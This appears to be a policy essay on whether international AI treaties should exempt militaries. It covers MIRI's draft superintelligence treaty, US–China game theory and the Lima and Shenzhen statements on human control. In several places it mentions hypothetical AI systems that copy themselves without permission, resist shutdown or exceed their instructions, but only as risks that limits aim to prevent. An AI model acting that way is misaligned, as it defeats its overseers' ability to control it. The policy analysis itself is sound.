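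Someone in the supply chain has to pay for complying with standards, and incompatible standards raise the cost. Cheverton advises defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible and to adopt civilian tools for risk assessment and safety. Regulation can also influence which skills are available and which problems skilled people want to work on. She calls her list a first cut of potential effects, and it does not estimate their size.

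The study could support an exemption. If civilian rules already make the products that armies buy safer and more expensive, then exempting armies sacrifices less safety than it seems to, and regulating them directly would make them pay for regulation twice. Trager and colleagues make a hopeful version of this argument. They expect civilian regulation to influence the safety of military AI indirectly, because most military technology depends on civilian supply chains, and to become the standard that people hold military AI to.

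The study is also evidence that an exemption does not protect armies from the effects of civilian rules. Cheverton expects reliance on exemptions to prove "ineffective at best". A defence ministry that accepts a civilian red line because the ministry itself is exempt may later find that its suppliers are bound. A ministry that foresees this has less reason to accept the red line, or will ask for an exemption that covers its suppliers too. Cheverton wants defence officials to keep their exemptions and also help write the civilian rules.

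Both readings are partly right, because only some rules affect the model a military buys. An army that buys a model benefits from the tests the supplier ran on it. A ban on mass surveillance brings no such benefit, because the supplier can sell the army the same model with or without the ban.

### The law that armies already have

Cheverton points out that humanitarian law covers the AI that armed forces use in operations, and the EU's legislators gave a similar reason for excluding military AI. Irma Arguello, of the security foundation NPSGlobal, adds that broader AI rules do not fully address the operational, procurement and security problems of military AI. A more general argument can be drawn from a comparison in ITU's *AI Governance Day*. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the talks on the Council of Europe convention, likens AI to engines and says governments regulate the drivers, the infrastructure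 and the effects on people, not the engine. He was not talking about armies, but the same logic would allow different rules for military and civilian uses of AI.

However, a system limit applies to the AI system itself, and little in humanitarian law covers a model that copies itself out of a military laboratory in peacetime. Even in war, it is uncertain how that law applies to technology shared by civilians and militaries. A civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that nobody has settled what this means for models, training data and computing facilities that serve both civilian and military users.

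Supporters can reply that armies have internal rules as well as humanitarian law. In NSPM-11, Trump required AI in the security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and made commanders accountable for its lawful use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the commentary with Nguyen, thinks that keeping humans accountable is the right approach to military AI. Armies also have their own reasons to respect some limits on AI systems, because generals don't want systems that ignore orders.

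A president can change such rules alone, which weakens this reply. Trump's memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses it of giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Horowitz himself writes that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. A treaty would also give foreign governments grounds to object if Washington changed its rules, which they don't have when the rules are only domestic policy.

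### Secrecy

An inspector who examines a military model might learn what it targets, which intelligence it draws on and how to defeat it. Even for commercial laboratories, Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to domestic regulators, partly because states might use an international monitoring body to gain access to each other's technology. Militaries have more to hide than these laboratories. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence because governments often do not publish their defence rules, and the absence of such rules from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence".

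That sentence can also support the case against an exemption. If outsiders can't tell whether an army has any rules, they have little reason to trust an exemption that relies on them. Secrecy also affects who can inspect a system more than it affects whether a rule should apply. The US government is already building its own testing methods and a test range for security uses of AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a separate order from June 2026 lets the NSA decide which advanced models count as frontier models for a voluntary review before release. People with security clearances can evidently examine frontier models.

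Supporters of an exemption reply that a security agency can vouch for a model only within its own government. Russia would not take the NSA's word that an American model complies. So they are right that ordinary audits won't work between states, but it doesn't follow that states should promise nothing. States can accept a limit without inspections, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did, though each then has to decide how far to trust the others.

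### Adoption first, extension later

Many people who dislike the exemption accept it because they expect it to be temporary. Trager and colleagues call civilian regulation "an important first step" towards regulating military AI, because regulators would learn monitoring techniques they could later adapt for armies. Harack listed "laying the groundwork for governing military AI" among the proposal's advantages in a 2024 talk, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Cheverton recounts that when the United States introduced a UN resolution on non-military AI in March 2024, its ambassador said the resolution might serve as a model for dialogue on military AI.

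*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites human rights norms as a precedent, since they began with commitments that were "wider in participation than they were deep". The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because human rights law grew mainly by adding duties and members, and the Universal Declaration of 1948 did not exempt armies. Ending a military exemption would instead mean taking back a freedom that states had bargained for.

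The agreement therefore needs a mechanism for reconsidering the exemption. A review clause, which makes the parties meet after some years to do this, is the easiest to get because it commits them only to talk. An added protocol could set rules for armed forces while leaving the main agreement unchanged. The CCW works this way and gained a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, but in November Russia showed how one member can hold up the next protocol. If the parties could adopt a protocol by majority vote, Russia could not block it, but it could still decline to join.

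An exemption that expires would be stronger. It might lapse after ten years unless all parties agreed to renew it, so a single refusal would end the exemption instead of preserving it. Trager and colleagues propose a similar device for trade, in which countries would write the import bans into domestic law before certification and so would have to act together to stop enforcing them. However, a military power could refuse to sign an agreement with an expiry clause, or withdraw before the exemption lapsed.

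The forum also matters, because the Council of Europe's Statute keeps the organisation out of national defence. Panellists at a conference session on its AI convention saw the convention as just the beginning of a system of norms, according to Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3*, but member states could not easily add a military protocol there.

The first premise and the last are in some tension, because the same governments have to refuse military rules now and accept them later. Something must change in between. Better monitoring could persuade a government that refuses because it can't check what its rivals are doing, but it would do little to persuade one that refuses because it wants the weapons. That government may want them more as AI improves. Trager and colleagues seem aware of the risk of waiting, since they call military regulation urgent and want states to pursue it in parallel.

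### Principle and price

Some governments would want an exemption even if every other state were ready to sign without one, because they believe defence belongs to the state alone. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, writes that the EU's military exclusion rests on a sovereign right to ensure national security and protect advanced defence capabilities. She finds the case for purely national control "increasingly feeble", because the effects of military AI cross borders and EU states already cooperate through the European Defence Fund. A government could fairly answer that funding weapons jointly is different from letting other states limit them.

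Others accept the exemption in order to reach an agreement. Trager and colleagues take this view, and some of the people who negotiated the Council of Europe convention probably did too. In February 2024, while the national security exemption was still in dispute, Schneider called the convention a "bridge for global cooperation" between European and other democratic states, according to ANSA (2024). The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes the broad exemption that followed as part of a compromise, which also let states choose how far to cover private companies. Campaigners thought the exemption was too much to concede. In an open letter that ARTICLE 19 published as *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, they asked negotiators to "reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence".

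Someone who accepts a military exemption only to get an agreement signed should want the narrowest one that achieves this, with an expiry date. A government that supports the exemption on principle would want it to be permanent, self-judging and wide enough to cover contractors and intelligence services. Proposing an expiry date would be one way to tell the two apart, but not a reliable one, because a government willing to give up its exemption can get more in return by pretending it isn't.

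## The case for binding military developers

A military exemption with an expiry date would still exempt armed forces for several years, and some people think that could be long enough for an irreversible disaster. Their main worry is artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research non-profit, has drafted an agreement to prevent it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superintelligence with present methods. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. A former British Defence Secretary who once considered nuclear war the most dangerous threat to humanity also argues for prohibiting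 superintelligence, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

The argument for including armed forces in such a ban has four premises. A system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it. States race mainly because they fear each other's military AI, so they would still have the same reason to race if militaries were exempt. Developers could move forbidden work into an exempt sector. Rival states will not trust limits on civilian AI while military programmes stay hidden.

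### Whether it matters who builds the system

Who builds an AI matters little for a red line on losing control of it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in the full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can write a goal directly into a model trained with current methods. An army's engineers would have the same problem as a company's. An army might keep its model on a more secure network, but it might also connect the model to weapons. Accepting this argument doesn't require believing that catastrophe is likely. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and report that many experts put the risk at about that level.

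The premise is weaker for the Beijing scientists' red line on weapons of mass destruction, although that red line is also a system limit. A nuclear weapons laboratory already knows how to design a warhead, so an AI system that helps with the design adds less danger there than it would in public hands, as long as no one steals it.

The premise mostly fails for use limits, because the danger depends on the user's power and intentions. An intelligence service that monitors a whole population can also arrest people, unlike a company that does the same. Supporters can instead argue that use limits should bind armed forces because states are the main or only possible violators of several of the proposed limits, such as the one on nuclear launch.

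### Fear as a reason to race

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that a superintelligence might neutralise nuclear deterrents, for example through cyberattacks. Chinese planners who believed that the United States was about to build one would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action to stop it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that rivals may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if it is not one. The United States could reduce that risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A limit that covered only American companies would do little to demonstrate this, because it is the Pentagon that worries Chinese planners.

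A commentary in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is. This fits Mahmood's observation that rivals have signed strategic arms treaties when they were roughly equal.

These works give good reasons why states might race out of fear, but they don't establish that fear is the main reason. Companies also race for money, and a civilian limit would slow that part of the race even with a military exemption. Some governments may just want superiority, and those governments would refuse to bind their armies. The premise probably holds in a weaker form, that an exemption leaves one strong motive for racing in place.

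### Moving forbidden work into the exempt sector

A military programme that took over forbidden work would need skilled people, chips and data. Few if any military programmes have enough of these today, and Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet. But a rich state could acquire what it needs.

Frontier AI development requires a fairly small staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to this work. David Luan, while head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A civilian ban would leave many of these people looking for work, and a defence laboratory could hire them.

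MIRI's draft would limit the training of a model to 10²⁴ operations, which 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors could perform in about twelve days and 10,000 could perform in little more than a day. The largest commercial training runs are far bigger, so a military that wanted to lead the field would need many more chips. However, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If exempt laboratories kept up that rate for three years, they would need only a twenty-seventh as much computing for the same capability.

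Data may be the smallest obstacle, because an army can take an existing model and train it further without collecting the original data. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published many of them for anyone to download.

How quickly the work could move depends on the wording of the exemption. If it covers contractors, the work doesn't have to move, because a company can continue it with the same staff and chips under a defence contract. If it covers only state laboratories, the government first has to recruit people and build data centres, which takes time and is hard to hide. The premise therefore doesn't require militaries to have the resources already, but it is much stronger against a wide exemption than a narrow one.

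### Trust between rivals

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks that a safety pact could work without trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Scher and colleagues expect the American and Chinese governments each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and a military exemption would allow both to hide them lawfully.

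However, including armed forces in the rule does not reveal what they are doing. A promise that nobody can check might reassure a rival no more than an exemption would, so this premise supports binding militaries only if there is some verification. Even with imperfect checks, a binding rule would make it a violation for a foreign military base to host a huge training run, and other states could demand an explanation if an intelligence service discovered one. Under an exemption, the same discovery would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

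### Armed forces in the draft agreements

MIRI's draft has no exemption for armed forces or intelligence services. Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The parties are states, so the promise includes their armies. Article IV likewise bars each state and anyone in its jurisdiction from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or training an existing one further with more than 10²³.

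Scher and colleagues also presume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend itself by showing that it was building a logistics system. A technical body may authorise larger training runs for activities that its director considers safe, such as medical technology. A defence ministry could presumably apply too, but the United States and China could each veto its request.

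The rules for medium-sized models may be the hardest for a military to accept. Before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must disclose all its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The US Army would need a Chinese official's signature to train such a model on its own intelligence reports. The draft allows lighter monitoring of chips at sensitive sites, with more automation and less physical access for foreigners, but training runs there would still need approval. Scher and colleagues admit that other parties may find the lighter monitoring unfair.

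The draft does not mention existing military AI. Models trained before the agreement may keep running, so an army could keep using the ones it has, including for targeting. Scher and colleagues allowed this partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research substantially. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, so a new draft would probably have to restrict running them as well, including the military's copies. The main articles consist almost entirely of system limits and do not ban autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

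To prevent secret projects, states would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After that, the draft relies on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers with a right to asylum, and short-notice inspections of suspected sites. But those inspections require consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own bases. This is a serious gap because the draft is meant for governments that don't trust each other. If there is credible evidence of a violation, other parties may respond with measures ranging from sanctions to military strikes on data centres.

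A party may withdraw with a year's notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This is the closest the draft comes to a self-judging clause for national security. But a departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, and it could still face military action if it then tried to build a superintelligence.

Article I of the treaty text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* binds states in almost identical words, and Article II repeats the presumption about unauthorised development. The text comes from the same MIRI team, so it hardly counts as independent support.

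*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a separate draft that Miotti co-wrote, mainly proposes a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of computing. Such a cap depends on the size of a training run, not its purpose, so it covers military runs as well as commercial ones unless the treaty exempts them. The draft borrows principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which lets five states keep their arsenals, but also from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every member's army.

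### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

All these drafts depend on the United States and China wanting restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), two lawyers, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that both countries should want it, because mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each.

The usual counterargument is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes that game with four payoffs, labelled R, S, T and P. Applied to a state that decides whether to race, they are:

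| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | R: both hold back | S: the state falls behind |
| **State races** | T: the state leads alone | P: both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state most prefers to race while its rival holds back (T), followed by mutual restraint (R), mutual racing (P), and holding back while its rival races (S). Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Martin and Kelly's conclusion requires each government to prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (R > T). Game theorists call this an assurance game if racing is still the best response to a rival that races.

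A government could prefer mutual restraint to racing alone if it thought the race was dangerous enough. Suppose it values leading alone safely at 10, mutual restraint at 6 and a global catastrophe at −30. If racing alone has a probability *p* of causing the catastrophe, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. This is less than 6 when *p* is above 10 percent. A government with the same values that put *p* at 2 percent would prefer to race. The numbers are only illustrative, but the argument depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be and how much they value supremacy.

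A state that holds back alone still faces the catastrophe its rival might cause, and it loses the race as well. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will therefore race even when they think ruin is likely, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. This objection is convincing when a government expects its rival to race, but much less so when it can see that the rival has stopped. Martin and Kelly's case therefore depends on visible restraint as well as belief in the danger. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit.

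Game theory does not settle the matter, because its results depend on the assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, first models the race as a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. This model may be too pessimistic, because in a single round neither side can punish cheating later. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from a chair in AI ethics at KU Leuven, concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions exist now.

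A military exemption would make Martin and Kelly's conclusion harder to reach. If both countries restrain their companies but not their militaries, each still has to fear the other's military AI, so mutual restraint is worth less to both. Its payoff (R) could fall below the payoff from defecting while the other country holds back (T), which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. So anyone persuaded by their argument has a reason to oppose the exemption.

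### Whether any military power would accept it

A rule that binds every army may attract only the states whose armies have no frontier AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that the United States and China are not ready to slow down, although they have plenty to talk about. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. Both countries could resist MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among its drawbacks, while Chinese negotiators might complain that it preserves that lead, because American companies could keep running the better models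 they already have.

Supporters reply that an agreement without the military powers would not reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

This reply is too strong as a general claim. Ten independent projects, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, together carry a risk of nearly 10 percent. If eight were civilian and two military, a rule that stopped only the civilian projects would cut the risk to about 2 percent. But if the military projects hired the people from the other eight and took over their work, much of that reduction could disappear. Whether a partial agreement is worth having therefore depends largely on how easily forbidden work can move into the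 exempt sector.

Supporters also argue that military powers could come to want the rule. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Armies would help enforce the limit as well as obey it. This framing is attractive for a defence ministry, but it works only if the ministry already believes that superintelligence is a greater threat than the country's rival.

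Scher and colleagues suggest getting there in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including being the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, and only then negotiate binding limits on training. Neither country would have to restrain its military's AI development at the start, which makes the plan easier to accept. But companies would also face no binding limits during those early stages, whereas a civilian agreement with a military exemption could bind them as soon as it took effect.

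## The case for separate limits agreed by military powers

Scher and colleagues would begin with a US–Chinese declaration against certain uses of AI and then negotiate binding limits on training. Supporters of a third position would mostly settle for the declaration. They would leave armed forces out of the general agreement on frontier AI and have the main military powers agree separately to a few narrow limits, chiefly to prevent an accidental war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the basic reasoning, which is that AI is too widely available for a complete ban on its military applications, but states may still be able to prohibit particular uses.

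Nuclear powers could also use separate limits to promise that AI will not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which would fill one of the worst gaps that a military exemption leaves.

### Why military powers might agree

Most proposed limits on military AI require a state to give up an advantage. A limit that prevents accidental war requires much less, because neither side wants a war that nobody ordered. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of accident the experts have in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the affected government has minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked.

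Leaders also like to keep such decisions for themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate them. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order the use of nuclear weapons, so he gives up very little by promising to keep AI out of that decision.

Martin and Kelly's game helps explain why this promise is easier to make than a promise to stop training frontier models. Stopping training requires more trust because a state that stops alone falls behind, whereas a state that keeps launch decisions in human hands loses little even if its rival automates them. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in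 the 1980s, but even it left the last step to officers in a bunker.

The same reasoning suggests that military powers will resist limits wherever machine speed wins battles. Scholars in China and the United States worry that combat could become too fast for humans to control, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar". But a navy that required human approval for every shot at an incoming missile could lose ships to a navy that didn't. CNAS (2022) pointed out that nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, while some shipboard defence systems did not.

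Military powers will therefore probably accept limits most easily on things they were not planning to do. Such limits can still be useful, because a government that believes its rival has kept humans in charge of its forces has less reason to automate its own, and a later leader would find it harder to reverse the policy quietly.

### The Biden–Xi statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

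The Lima statement is narrower than a 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. It covers the decision itself but not the information behind it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the concern that AI tools will distort that information and that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus of options. The Lima statement would allow a president to pick from such a menu, because the president would still be making the decision.

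Specialists mostly treated the statement as a beginning. Three weeks after the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, looked for ways to manage AI in nuclear command that went further than keeping a human in the process. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, whom War on the Rocks interviewed in 2026, called the statement a valuable first step with much work left. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with former US officials, also presents it as only a starting point.

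The two countries have made little visible progress on the nuclear wording since. Lora Saalman of SIPRI observed in February 2026 that both showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, AsiaOne reported. This does not break the Lima promise as long as a human makes the final decision.

### The Brookings proposals

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published two proposals under the title *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote one from an American perspective, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote the other from a Chinese perspective. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

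Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Both went further than the Lima statement by covering cyberattacks that could lead to nuclear war as well as the launch decision.

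Jiang added a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

A promise of human control could make an accident look worse, which makes the hotline more important. If Washington has promised that only humans order attacks, and an American system then attacks a Chinese network by mistake, Beijing has more reason to think that somebody ordered it. The two governments would need a quick and believable way to correct that impression. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would provide one. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon,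 and she expects them to say nothing in a crisis until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which could take days.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but later that month Trump and Xi agreed on something resembling Jiang's hotline. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the same dialogue, using "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI.

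Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary ways for rivals to become more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI development and have no verification or enforcement.

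### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said at a dinner in New York that the United States would seek a channel for reporting risks and an exchange on how to test large models. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the speech, does not mention military decisions. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that an understanding on military decisions was one of the summit's major achievements.

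The details depend on Bessent's wording, and he described the understanding in three ways, all of which Lawder and Chiacu quote. They differ a good deal in scope:

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover, read literally |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, including an autonomous weapon's choice of target |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, but from start to finish |
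| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only the start of a major operation |

"SI" stands for superintelligence. Under the last version, a general could order an air campaign and let AI choose every target. The word "involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because an officer who approves a recommendation without time to read it is arguably involved.

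Neither government appears to have published a text, and China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials may think the general phrase covers them, or Bessent may have described a loose conversation as an agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

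If Bessent's account is right, Trump accepted an unwritten limit on his own armed forces in Shenzhen. On the same day, he opposed global regulation of AI in front of the other Asia-Pacific leaders, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. This counts against the view that civilian rules are always easier to agree. In the same week, his diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. These events fit the third position quite well, since its supporters expect military powers to accept a narrow limit against accidental war and refuse the rest.

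### Declarations, summits and UN votes

Other states have also tried to agree on principles for military AI, but none of the results is binding. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its measures include careful testing, operator training, oversight by senior officials and the ability to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but Washington dropped this from the version it opened for endorsement that November. Nearly 60 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The Trump administration has not rescinded it but seems to give it little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

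Support at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, has shrunk:

| Summit | States that supported the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

The A Coruña document contained only voluntary principles. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. If governments hesitate over voluntary principles for this reason, that is a bad sign for any broad military rule. The problem is less serious for a limit on nuclear launch, because a state loses little by adopting one alone.

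In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, general resolutions win more support than specific ones. The December 2024 resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. A year later, fewer than 120 states supported a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. More than 40 abstained, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

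The United States had already agreed with China on human control of nuclear decisions before the vote on nuclear command, so it evidently objected to something other than that principle. Nuclear powers may prefer limits they write themselves to limits written by other states. That supports the idea of a separate agreement among military powers, but the states with the most to lose from a vague text would then have no part in drafting it.

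### What the separate limits would not cover

All the US–Chinese limits so far apply only to how AI is used. An army could train a model that copies itself without permission, or one that its operators cannot shut down, and still comply with both the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding. If the general agreement exempted armed forces as well, no international rule would apply to that model until somebody used it in a major operation, and perhaps not even then.

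This gap matters even if the only aim is to prevent accidental war. Sisson's reasons for keeping humans in charge include the possibility that an autonomous system will malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. A rule about who may order an attack does not stop a system from attacking without an order. To prevent that, armed forces would have to build and test systems that stay within their instructions and that operators can stop. These requirements are system limits. Of the texts discussed here, only the 2023 declaration comes close to setting them, with its measure on deactivating systems. Military powers that take accidental war seriously therefore have a reason to accept at least some system limits for their own laboratories.

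Armies want systems that obey orders, which should be enough to make them fix obvious failures. This is a weaker safeguard against rare failures, because a government in a hurry to deploy a system will suffer only part of the harm if it goes wrong, and its rival will suffer much of the rest.

The limits also lack verification, and an outsider could hardly tell whether a person or a machine had made a given decision. A limit on nuclear launch depends less on verification than most because a state loses little if its rival cheats, which also makes the limit easy to accept. Cheating matters more for Jiang's red line on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. A government that suspected its rival of preparing such an attack would have a strong reason to automate its own defences, and perhaps its own retaliation.

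### Whether a principle can become precise later

Supporters of separate limits reply that diplomats often agree on a principle first and settle its terms afterwards. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, and two years later Bessent described something that would cover all major military actions. By that measure the principle has broadened, but it has also become less precise. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is fairly clear, whereas "major" could mean anything from a single missile strike to an invasion.

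Efforts to agree on definitions have been discouraging. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue needed parallel American and Chinese lists of terms to understand each other's meaning. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the teams still had no agreed glossary and that "meaningful human control" did not appear in the American terminology. Jiang's 2026 proposal again calls for a shared definition of that phrase, so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

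Differences in how governments assign responsibility for AI are another obstacle. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, so it is less clear who would negotiate a definition for the American side.

The Cold War offers a more hopeful example. In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies promised to keep "well clear" of each other and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They considered fixed minimum distances but never agreed on any. The agreement still seems to have worked, because officers from both navies met every year to review incidents and raise complaints, which gave "well clear" a practical meaning that the text lacked.

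The US–Chinese AI dialogue could do the same for "major", although it would have less evidence to draw on. Two captains can see how close their ships came, but neither Washington nor Beijing can see how much a human contributed to the other's decision to attack. A list would probably be easier to agree on than a general definition. It could start with nuclear use and attacks on nuclear command systems, which both Sisson and Jiang already include, and leave conventional operations for later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least publish the sentence they agreed on in Shenzhen.

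## Defence opposition to autonomous weapons rules

Supporters of exempting armed forces from AI red lines rely heavily on CCW members' failure in November 2026 to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. A common explanation is that defence ministries, armed forces and their suppliers blocked the negotiations. If so, they would probably also oppose a frontier AI red line that covered them, and an exemption might persuade them to accept it. If a few governments instead objected for wider reasons, an exemption would achieve less.

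### The military case against new rules

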